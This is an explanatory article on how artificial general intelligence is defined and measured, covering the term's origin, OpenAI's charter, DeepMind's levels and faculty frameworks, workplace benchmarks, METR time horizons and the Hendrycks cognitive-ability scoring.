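# Definitions of artificial general intelligence: general task competence, learning ability and the ARC test of abstract reasoning

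## Where the term came from and what a definition has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with intelligence as general as a human's. The term contrasts with narrow AI, such as a chess program or speech transcription software, which does only one kind of thing. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, and DeepSeek, a Chinese rival, both describe AGI as their goal. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a critical study of how companies and researchers use the term, observes that it has no agreed definition and argues that the competing definitions present choices about values as if they were technical questions.

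The disagreement over definitions became hard to ignore in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and said that AGI might have arrived or be imminent. The science journalist George Musser pointed out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that by some older definitions AGI had arrived several years earlier, while by others current systems still lacked essential faculties.

### Origin of the term

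The earliest known use of the phrase dates from 1997 and came from outside the research community that later adopted it. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, Mark Gubrud warned that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could upset the military balance between great powers. He needed a term for software that could take over the human part of an arms industry. He defined it as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can replace a human mind in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations, such as running a mine, piloting an airplane or planning a battle. He added that such systems did not have to copy the brain or be conscious.

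Almost nobody noticed, and the phrase that spread came from a separate suggestion a few years later. Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who spread it, describes its origin in a blog post, *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (Goertzel, 2011), and in an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (MIRI, 2013). Around 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious AI projects with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too provocative, since narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but nobody suggested anything better.

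The first-hand accounts agree on this outline but differ on details. Goertzel says his book with Pennachin, *Artificial General Intelligence*, was published in 2005, but the publisher's record dates the hardcover to 30 November 2006. Peter Voss, another member of the circle, told an Intel podcast that he, Goertzel and Legg chose the title together, whereas DeepMind's *The road to AGI* credits Legg alone. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* dates the term to the mid-20th century. That date fits "artificial intelligence", which John McCarthy proposed in the 1950s, but none of the people involved supports it for AGI.

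The futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for roughly the same idea, but Goertzel had two objections to that term. Its opposite is "weak AI", which seemed needlessly insulting to the builders of systems such as Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion. Philosophers also used "strong AI" in John Searle's sense, for the thesis that a system that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "General intelligence" recalled the "g factor" of psychology, the common factor that many psychologists infer from the fact that people who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others. Goertzel acknowledged weaknesses in his own term, writing that no real system will ever be totally general and that nobody has a fully clear idea of what intelligence means.

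A workshop followed in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, then a full conference at the University of Memphis in 2008 and one every year after that. Goertzel told MIRI that the workshop revealed many researchers who had kept quiet about their interest in general intelligence because they feared for their reputations. He kept the conferences neutral about method so that people with quite different ideas of how to build AGI could share a goal. That neutrality probably helped the community grow, but it also meant the community could form without first agreeing on a test of success.

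Outsiders have interpreted the new label differently. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024), in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, describes it as an attempt to recapture the original aspirations of the field's pioneers. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, calls it a pejorative in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* She says it divided researchers into those with a serious aim and those supposedly wasting their time, although work on "narrow" problems such as games later helped advance machine intelligence.

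### From any human task to work at a computer

Early descriptions of a generally intelligent machine included physical tasks. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. In the coffee test, a later proposal often credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine must enter a stranger's house and make a pot of coffee.

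Mitchell explains in Scientific American why physical tasks dropped out of definitions of AGI. Roboticists ran into what they call Moravec's paradox, the observation from 1988 that things people find easy are often hard for machines, and the reverse. Computers did difficult mathematics, while robots failed at folding laundry and turning doorknobs. As it became clear that handling objects would stay difficult, the common definitions narrowed to mastery of cognitive tasks, and then to whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Science News describes a further narrowing, to computer tasks with economic value, such as writing code or accurate prose.

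Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do. In Science Friday's *‘Artificial General Intelligence’ Is Apparently Coming. What Is It?* (2025), Mitchell called the word "cognitive" a caveat, because the companies exclude physical work such as fixing plumbing or reroofing a house, which ChatGPT is not going to do.

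Her sequence reconstructs a general trend, and not every definition fits it. In 1997 Gubrud was thinking of places such as mines and aircraft, but he already wrote of replacing human brains there and did not require a machine with hands. The trend still matters for any claim that AGI has been achieved, because a system that can do all office work but cannot make coffee would qualify under the definitions at the end of the sequence but not under those at the beginning.

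While the range of tasks shrank, the level of skill that many people expect rose. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence, a machine far better than any human. He treats generality and skill as separate dimensions, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but, in his view, general. Because the term is so loosely defined, Mitchell predicted on Science Friday in January 2025 that people would try to claim AGI had been achieved by redefining it to match whatever systems they had at the end of the year.

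### Language models and benchmarks

Most current claims about AGI concern language models. A language model is a program that learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next word in a passage. It produces sentences, answers and computer code by repeating that prediction. Musser explains that predicting well requires grammar and considerable knowledge of the world the text describes. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the models of that time already qualified as AGI, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

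To compare such systems, researchers use benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and the score measures how well a system meets a definition. As with a school exam, a high score can come from memory, if the questions or close copies of them were in the model's training text. Tests designed for people, such as the bar exam, have a related problem, which Mitchell describes in Scientific American. A machine that gets a lawyer's score cannot necessarily do the other things that a person with that score can do. The exam works for people because certain skills usually occur together in them, which may not be true of machines.

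### Five choices in every definition

A definition of AGI has to settle whether to judge a system by its performance or by its ability to learn. Before Deep Blue, many people assumed that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess at grandmaster level, but Deep Blue did so without it, as Mitchell recalled on Science Friday. One response is to keep judging systems by what they can do, but on a range of tasks too wide for any specialised method to cover. Researchers at Google DeepMind led by Meredith Ringel Morris did this in 2023, and deliberately left aside how a system produces its results.

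The other response is to judge a system by how it learns new skills. Psychologists use the term fluid intelligence for the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, such as working out the rules of a strange game by playing it, as opposed to applying stored knowledge, such as a memorized formula. The psychologist Gary Lupyan notes in Scientific American that high-school students now pass calculus classes that would have been beyond anyone a few hundred years ago. He says this does not make them more intelligent than their ancestors, because humanity has accumulated more knowledge since then. A language model takes in much of that knowledge at once. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the whole internet, and would learn better than people from far less reading.

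The dispute is over how well success on known tasks predicts success on new ones. If the first reliably predicted the second, it would hardly matter which one a definition counted.

Even if physical work is excluded, a definition has to settle how many tasks a system must master and whether it must master all of them. According to Scientific American, the DeepMind proposal doesn't specify which tasks, or how many of them, separate a general system from a narrow one. How results are combined matters just as much. Current systems are far above human level at some tasks and below it at others, which researchers call jaggedness. An average over all tasks hides the weak results, but if a system must pass every task, its weakest result determines whether it qualifies.

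Some psychologists doubt that a complete list makes sense. Alison Gopnik argues in the same article that being better at one cognitive ability can mean being worse at another. She says that what makes young children fast and flexible learners also makes them poor long-term planners. If she is right, no mind could have the best possible score on everything, and "general" can only mean general over some chosen range.

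A definition of AGI that compares machines with humans has to specify which humans. The human baseline, meaning the performance a machine's score is compared with, may come from an average person, a skilled one or the best in the world. The choice matters most for tasks that take training. Most adults have never drafted a contract, so a machine can do it better than the average adult and still be useless to a law firm. The choice matters much less for tasks that nearly everyone does well, such as following a conversation. Some authors use several levels instead of a single cut-off. The lowest grade of AGI in the DeepMind scheme compares a system with an unskilled person, and the higher grades set a higher standard. In the podcast episode *The arrival of AGI* (2025), Legg distinguishes levels from minimal to full AGI.

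A definition has to settle how reliable and how autonomous a system must be. A system that can do a task may still fail at it half the time. Small error rates also add up over long jobs. If a system gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time, errors are independent, and any mistake spoils the result, it completes the whole job correctly only about 60% of the time. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, reports one estimate that an AI system can work alone for 12 hours if a 50% success rate is enough, but for only 70 minutes if it must succeed 80% of the time.

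Autonomy, the degree to which a system works without human help, is hard to score. The same commentary describes a demonstration in which OpenAI asked two of its models to build a job-search website for a person changing careers. The older model worked for 13 minutes and 15 seconds without contacting the user and delivered a finished site. Astra, the newer model, stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person wanted to enter. Measuring autonomy by time without human contact would give the older model the higher score, though most clients would probably have preferred to be asked.

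A definition has to settle whether it applies to a model alone or to a model with its harness. A language model by itself only takes in and produces text, and sometimes images. To play a game or run a business, it needs a harness, the software that supplies its prompts, tools and memory during a task. A harness may let the model run calculations, search the web or keep notes from one step to the next. Huxiu reports that a model's scores on the same set of problems differed by 37 percentage points depending on the interface it used.

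It can be reasonable to score a model together with its tools, because people use notebooks and calculators too, and a customer gets the model and tools together. But engineers can build their own understanding of a problem into the harness, and then the score partly measures the engineers. This seems to be a problem when the harness contains a step-by-step strategy for one particular test, but not when it only adds a general-purpose notebook. Many harnesses fall somewhere in between.

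### Three families of definition

Most definitions belong to one of three families. A performance definition is based on what a system can already do, such as most paid work, the standard in OpenAI's charter. An ability-profile definition lists human cognitive abilities and requires human-level performance on each. A learning definition is based on how well a system acquires new skills, which is how the computer scientist François Chollet approaches intelligence. Authors who agree on what to measure may still disagree about baselines, reliability and harnesses.

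## AGI as performing the work that people do

The best-known performance definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter includes no test for AGI and no list of the work that counts. In a 2024 interview quoted by Scientific American, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time and that two people would probably not agree even on the year it was reached. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles he published in April 2026 deal more with the present and less with a future AGI. Commentators still return to the 2018 wording when a new model appears, as the Indian newspaper Business Standard did with GPT-6 Astra.

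### What the charter's conditions require

"Highly autonomous" excludes a system that needs a person to direct every step. To show autonomy, a developer would have to publish records of whole jobs that show every human intervention and the hours people spent checking and repairing the result.

The word "systems" covers the harness as well as the model. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) presents a harness that keeps a record of progress outside the model, starts each subtask afresh and passes on only results that it has verified. Different models did better on long computer tasks when they used it. The plural also leaves open whether one system has to do everything. A thousand specialised programs, each better than people at one occupation, could together satisfy the wording, although hardly anyone would call them general. Convincing evidence would have to come from one system, in one configuration,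 working across many occupations.

To "outperform humans", a system must do better than they do, not just match them. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, an essay from early 2026, takes specialists as the human baseline, because they are the people employers hire. He reads the charter's condition as met when you would prefer to hire an AI for almost any job. The natural test would be to give practising professionals and the system the same assignments, have judges compare the results without knowing who produced them, and report what each result cost.

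OpenAI's phrase "economically valuable work" seems to include all paid work, even physical jobs such as nursing and roofing. Morris and colleagues (2023), in the Google DeepMind paper "Levels of AGI", doubt that OpenAI meant to include physical work, since the company closed its robotics research division in 2021. If physical work counts, the evidence has to include robots; otherwise, the definition covers a much smaller part of the economy than its wording suggests. Morris and colleagues also point out that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined economic value, or only an indirect one through the books a writer sells or the company a manager runs.

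The remaining term, "most", means the system must be able to do more than half of some total, but neither the charter nor any later definition of this kind specifies that total.

### Levels instead of a threshold

Morris and colleagues wanted a definition that would be useful before anyone reached AGI. They grade a system by performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with people, and by generality, meaning the range of tasks on which it performs that well.

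| Level | Human comparison | Narrow example | General systems placed here in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | people doing online piecework through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | voice assistants such as Siri | none |
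| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | the grammar checker Grammarly | none |
| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | none |

From level 2 upwards, the percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. For a test of English writing, these are adults who are literate and fluent in English. A general system gets the highest level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so it may be far better on some. In the authors' judgement, the chatbots of September 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. That made them Emerging AGI overall. Todd notes that a 2025 update of the paper still placed current systems at that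 level.

"AGI" without a qualifier now often means the Competent level. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, uses the term for median human performance on most cognitive tasks and cites the scheme for this definition. Morris and colleagues match OpenAI's threshold of labour replacement with level 4, Exceptional. This is a demanding reading of the charter, since "outperform humans" could literally describe a system slightly better than the ordinary practitioner, which is close to level 2. The gap between the 50th and 99th percentiles of lawyers or engineers is very large.

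The scheme also separates autonomy from capability, which the charter combines. Autonomy has its own scale, from a tool that a person fully controls to an agent that acts alone. Greater capability makes higher autonomy possible but does not require it. For example, a hospital might use an Expert system only as a consultant. That system would seem to fall short of the charter's definition, but only because of the hospital's policy. Law and custom can also keep a capable system out of a job, so Morris and colleagues want a definition to count what a system could do, whether or not anyone deploys it.

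"Levels of AGI" leaves open what share of tasks a system must be able to do, but suggests that it would be very high and probably below 100%, since individual people are also inconsistent across tasks. The paper does require what it calls metacognitive tasks, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, so its definition, though based on performance, also depends partly on the ability to learn.

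### The typical person and the expert at a computer

Shane Legg, one of the paper's authors, has also proposed a lower and simpler standard. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he calls an artificial agent minimal AGI if it can "at least do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". He argues that a machine held to an even lower standard would fail at things we expect of anybody, while many people would fail to meet a much higher one. He uses "full AGI" for a system that can do everything human minds have achieved, including developing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies.

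Legg's test has two stages. The system first attempts a large set of tasks, perhaps thousands, on which the testers know typical human performance, and a single failure disqualifies it. If it passes, a team gets a month or two to search for any cognitive task that people can typically do and the system cannot. The team may look inside the system and use any method it likes. If the team finds no such task, Legg would call the system AGI for practical purposes. In December 2025 he thought current systems would fail because they were poor at learning a job over an extended period and at some kinds of visual reasoning, such as recognizing that a car that looks smaller may only be further away.

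The wording of this bar has shifted. Legg wrote on social media that by AGI he meant better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks that humans can typically do. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, calls this a subtle redefinition that moves the goalposts from what the two men had publicly discussed a year earlier. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* argues instead that the bar has risen so far that almost all people, the usual examples of general intelligence, would fail it.

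Neither the baseline of typical people nor the charter's standard implies the other, although the first may seem easier to meet. A system could match ordinary adults at everything they can do without training and still be unable to replace an accountant. A system that did more than half of all paid work could still fail Legg's test by miscounting the lines in a diagram, because the test allows no exceptions.

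A third combination, a high baseline with a narrow range of work, appears in a 2026 post by the entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He defines AGI as an AI "as good as most human experts" at most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer, and he thinks Anthropic's newest model almost meets this standard. He acknowledges that this leaves out the physical world, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

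### Workplace benchmarks

Several benchmarks from 2026 test the part of the work in these definitions that is done on a computer. For *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) asked more than 250 experts for completed projects that had taken them days or weeks. The team started from the US government's classification of occupations, dropped sectors whose core work is not digital and sorted the rest into 55 fields. The benchmark has 1,490 tasks, of which only 150 are public, so that developers cannot train their models on the others. One task is to move a running cheetah from one video into footage of another race, which involves tracking, cutting out, compositing and matching colours. A program usually scores the result against the expert's own. Many tasks also have a requirement that the system must meet before quality counts. For example, a planned cutting path for a machine tool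 scores zero if it would cause a collision, however accurate the rest is.

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests AI systems on office workflows that run across several applications, such as a customer database, an inbox and a calendar. The system must discover how to operate each application and follow a written policy while working with records that are sometimes misleading. The score depends only on whether the correct data ends up in the right places. According to *AssetForge* (2026), the public set has 100 tasks in each of six business areas, and a system may give at most 50 responses per task.

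*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) consists of 108 long tasks in a real desktop environment. To file an expense claim, for example, the system must follow a guide, find the amounts in receipts and bank records, recover the employee's details from an old report, react to an email that arrives halfway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. Systems receive a binary score, which counts only tasks completed in full, and a partial score, which gives credit for intermediate results at about 27 checkpoints per task.

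| Benchmark | What a correct result is measured against | Best score in the original paper, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | an expert's finished project or a rubric | 24.0% completed in full (GPT-5.5) | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | correct data in every application | below 10% | 41.4% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | checkpoints that two people verified by doing the task | 20.6% completed in full, 54.8% partial (Claude Opus 4.8) | 72.6% |

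The last column contains OpenAI's own figures, which Business Standard reports without the scoring rule. On OSWorld 2.0, 72.6% would be a huge advance from 20.6% if it counts only finished tasks, but a much more modest one from 54.8% if it includes partial credit. The same uncertainty applies to Agents' Last Exam, where GPT-5.5's average partial score was about 42%, weighting the three difficulty tiers by their number of tasks. Under either scoring rule, the systems improved quickly, and the "below 10%" figure from April 2026 is badly out of date.

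Testing whether a machine can "outperform humans" requires people and machines to do the same tasks under the same rules, and none of the three benchmarks does this. People only supplied the reference answers or checked that the tasks were feasible. A score of 59% therefore doesn't show whether a competent professional, given the same instructions and the same strict scoring, would have reached 100% or 75%. Benchmarks with expert human graders come closer to a direct comparison, but grading is expensive. Sun and colleagues consider two of these, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, the most similar to their own benchmark, and find that GDPval covers 16 of the 55 fields and the Remote Labor Index covers 14.

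Most headline scores also leave out cost. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at about $72 per attempt, or roughly $350 per completed task. That is expensive for work a person does in an hour or two, and it excludes the cost of finding out which attempts failed. Prices change quickly, so this figure will become outdated, but an employer deciding whether they would "prefer to hire" the AI, in Todd's phrase, would certainly consider the cost.

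### Half the time or four times out of five

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, which makes the reliability problem easy to see. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has a model attempt them. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR fits a curve to that decline. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. The 12 hours and 70 minutes that Huxiu reported for one system are its horizons at 50% and 80% success. Both figures are the time a person would need, and the system itself may take much more or less.

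The 50% and 80% horizons differ by a factor of ten because the chance of success falls slowly as tasks get longer. METR models the chance of success on a task of length t as 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where h is the 50% horizon and b sets the steepness. With h at 12 hours, an 80% horizon of 70 minutes implies that b is about 0.6. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the 95% horizon would be about five minutes. The same results can therefore suggest that an AI model can handle more than a day's work or only five minutes of it, depending on how reliable the work has to be.

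The right bar depends on how much harm a failure does and how easily someone notices it. A programmer with good automatic tests can run a model that fails half the time, throw away the failures and still benefit. A payroll department cannot do this, because checking the result may take as long as doing the work. The charter's phrase "highly autonomous" seems to point towards the stricter bars, since a system that needs a person to sort its good results from the bad is not working alone.

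A horizon also depends on the kind of task METR used to measure it. The curve above gives a success rate of about 77% on tasks that take a person 1.6 hours. On OSWorld 2.0, where the median task takes that long, the best system in the original paper completed 20.6% of tasks. Success there also fell with length, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finishing 20% to 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. The models usually got part of the way, and typically failed by dropping a stated constraint, missing a message that arrived during the task or submitting without a final check. They devoted less than 7% of their effort to finding and repairing their own mistakes. A little more computation raised partial scores, but raising full completion took much more.

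### Jobs, tasks and the meaning of "most"

A system that passed all of these tests might still be unable to hold a job. Each benchmark task begins with a description of what someone wants and ends with a result that a program can check. Sun and colleagues rejected proposals that did not fit this pattern. Their example of an unsuitable task is designing a role-playing game with monsters, because there is no objective way to decide whether the design is right. Game studios pay people to do this work. The selection is reasonable for a benchmark, but it excludes work in which someone has to decide what is worth making, which may be the hardest for machines.

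A job also continues from one task to the next. Legg observes that people expect a new employee to learn over time, not to know everything on arrival. The benchmark *Agents' Last Exam* does not measure this learning, because each task stands alone. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is an attempt to measure it with connected assignments, in which experience from earlier work can help with later work. François Chollet's objection that a developer can produce skill at known tasks with enough training data also applies to work benchmarks. *AssetForge*, for example, generates practice tasks for business agents, and a comparison with the 600 public AutomationBench tasks found no copies. A model that scores well after such training has not cheated and may be quite useful, but its score is weak evidence of how it would cope in an office that works differently.

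Another difficulty is deciding how to measure "most" work. One can count occupations, hours or wages, and the choice matters because current systems perform unevenly across fields. On Agents' Last Exam, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 averaged roughly 55% to 85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, but below 25% in education. There are far more teachers than computational mathematicians, so weighting by employment would give a lower result than treating all fields alike. The OSWorld 2.0 team weighted its tasks by wages instead, and found the largest shares in document preparation (23.8%) and in software and databases (17.8%).

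Even an agreed total would not stay fixed, because automation changes what work is worth. Suppose an economy has 100 units of paid work, and machines learn to do 60 of them at one-twentieth of the price. At the old prices, machines now do 60% of the valuable work, and the charter's condition appears to hold. At the new prices, their work is worth 3 units against 40 for what people still do, so the machines' share is about 7%. It falls further if people then find new things to pay each other for. Measured at current prices, a developer could automate one occupation after another and never reach "most". Measured at 2018 prices, the threshold stays fixed, but it reflects an economy that is gradually being replaced. Fixed prices seem better for judging a claim about AGI, since automating more work should not reduce the machines' measured share, but whoever makes the claim would have to name the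 year.

### The case for an economic definition

These defects are serious if AGI is meant to be a scientific concept. The 4 gravitons blog post *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* argues that this is the wrong aim. The philosopher Shannon Vallor had compared general intelligence to phlogiston, a supposed substance that chemists once used to explain fire. The blogger largely agrees about the science, since what we call intelligence consists of many separate abilities, but replies that a product does not need a scientific essence. The term "word processor" doesn't name a natural kind either, but everyone knows what it means. Word processors did not take over every task of a 1960s secretary, yet they changed office work completely. AGI in this sense is a machine that does enough intellectual tasks well enough that people use it instead of hiring someone.

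Todd gives the social reason for setting the threshold at human level. An AI with a narrower range of abilities than people remains a tool that makes workers more productive, as electricity and computers did. An AI that can do almost everything people do would be more like an addition to the labour force, and could lead to explosive growth or to people losing control of their affairs. Neither effect depends on whether the machine learns as humans do. A worker who loses a job to an AI is no better off if the AI needed a million examples to learn what a child could learn from five. The question in OpenAI's charter is therefore more relevant than an abstract reasoning score to anyone who has to plan for unemployment or tax revenue.

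This defence justifies defining AGI by work better than it justifies setting the threshold at most work. Hiring figures would show that AI had replaced most labour only after it had happened, which is another reason to measure capability before deployment, as Morris and colleagues propose. Large consequences could also come before AI reaches the threshold. Todd mentions systems that are superb at scientific research but cannot do most other jobs. Such a system might greatly speed up technology without qualifying as AGI under the charter. Conversely, Legg does not expect minimal AGI to transform the world by itself, because the typical person does not invent a successor to quantum theory.

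## AGI as a full set of human cognitive abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI by its mental abilities, as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". Versatility is the breadth of its abilities, and proficiency is its level in each. The paper gives the iPhone as an example of a technology that can earn billions without being generally intelligent. It uses a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a machine that would make human labour obsolete. Its 33 authors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims that AGI is near.

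### Ten abilities from the psychology of intelligence

The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which three psychologists developed from the statistics of mental tests. Researchers give many people a variety of tests and look for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Each group suggests an underlying ability. The theory has three layers, with more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom, broad abilities above them and the general factor, g, at the top, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) reports that nearly all major IQ tests now follow this scheme.

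Kevin McGrew, the psychologist who merged Carroll's model with that of Cattell and Horn, co-wrote the AGI definition. His own list has 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and bodily movement. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical abilities because they wanted to measure the mind rather than sensors or limbs. They also split long-term memory, a single entry in McGrew's list, into storing new information and retrieving what is already stored.

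Each of the ten resulting abilities is worth 10 points, and a system that scores 100 counts as AGI. The paper supplies task descriptions and sample questions instead of a fixed dataset, so anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available. Answering the samples correctly does not prove that a system has the ability, and the authors advise graders to rephrase questions in case a developer trained its model on them. This flexibility keeps the test from becoming outdated, but two graders can reach different totals for the same system.

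| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | plan a trip around flights and a meeting | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
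| Long-term memory storage | recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | transcribe a talk; say which note is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

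GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4. Ten of those points came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored nothing because, in the authors' assessment, it could not process images or sound. Another 13 came from mathematics and reasoning. Neither model could store anything new over the long term. In retrieval, both earned 4 of the 6 points for producing ideas fluently and none of the 4 for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

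GPT-5 also lost reasoning points on two abilities that matter for definitions of AGI based on learning. It got only 2 of the 4 points for induction, the discovery of an underlying rule, and missed the single point for adaptation. The adaptation task is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person works out an unstated sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong" after each card. The framework also places the ARC puzzles under on-the-spot reasoning, so a perfect ARC result could affect at most a tenth of the total score.

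Some people argue that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tests a version of this argument against several definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, and finds that the definition of AGI as a full set of human cognitive abilities does not support it. The argument uses that definition's human baseline but omits its requirement of breadth.

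The published scores are now old. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still relied on the original paper's figures. Early in 2026, Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 with a good harness would do better, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100% on every ability. That guess covers only one model, and the 57% is little guide to how GPT-6 Astra would score.

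### How one missing ability changes the average

The total is an arithmetic mean, so a high score on one ability can make up for a low score on another. Suppose a system scores 95 out of 100 for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics; 90 for reasoning and speed; 85 for working memory and hearing; and 80 for retrieval and vision. The table shows how its score for the tenth ability, long-term memory storage, changes the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores) and the minimum.

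| Memory storage score | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 88.0 | 87.8 | 80 |
| 20 | 81.5 | 76.0 | 20 |
| 2 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 2 |
| 0 | 79.5 | 0 | 0 |

When storage falls from 85 to 2, the arithmetic mean drops by about eight points, and a reader who saw only the total would hardly guess that the system forgets everything overnight. The geometric mean loses almost a third of its value, and the minimum falls to 2. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with a total of 90% and no memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. They also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, which fits the minimum much better than the arithmetic mean they chose.

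The geometric mean also has a drawback, because it can depend heavily on whether a grader gives a very poor performance one point or none. The scheme gives whole points out of ten, so the lowest score above zero for storage is 10 out of 100. In the example, that single point would raise the geometric mean from 0 to 71.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* proposes replacing the single average with a range of averages, set by an exponent, p, that controls how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. The standard formula, the power mean, raises each of the ten scores to the power p, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/p. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, letting it approach 0 gives the geometric mean, and very negative values approach the minimum. With storage at 2, the system above scores 79.7 at p = 1 and 16.6 at p = −1. GPT-5 would score 57% at p = 1,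 about 49% at p = 0.5, and 0% when p is zero or negative. The paper plots the score over a range of exponents and uses the area under the curve as its measure. It justifies this approach by arguing that a severe deficiency in one mental faculty usually impairs a person's functioning as a whole.

Under any of these averages, a system scores 100 only if it gets full marks on every ability. The choice of average therefore affects how close to AGI a system appears to be, but not whether it passes.

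### DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026, a Google DeepMind team that included Legg and Morris published a framework that does not give a single overall score. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides general intelligence into ten faculties and proposes reporting a "cognitive profile" of strengths and weaknesses. The blog post that announced the framework, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), lists the faculties as perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Generation means producing outputs such as speech or actions, metacognition means monitoring one's own thinking, and executive functions include planning and suppressing a wrong first response.

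DeepMind's list gives much more weight to how a mind manages itself than the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues does. Planning is a main part of one faculty on DeepMind's list but earns only 1 point out of 100 in the Hendrycks scheme. DeepMind also treats social cognition as a separate faculty, while Hendrycks and colleagues divide social skills among knowledge, vision and reasoning. DeepMind's list has no separate entries for general knowledge, reading and writing, or mathematics, which supplied 29 of GPT-5's 57 points in the Hendrycks scheme, so the same model could look considerably weaker on DeepMind's list.

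Burnell and Kelly also describe a different human baseline, a demographically representative sample of adults. Testers give the system tasks that its developers have not seen, give the same tasks to the sample, and then locate the system within the range of human results for each faculty. The sample sets a lower standard than a well-educated adult for anything people learn at school, but the procedure would at least produce measured human results on the same tasks.

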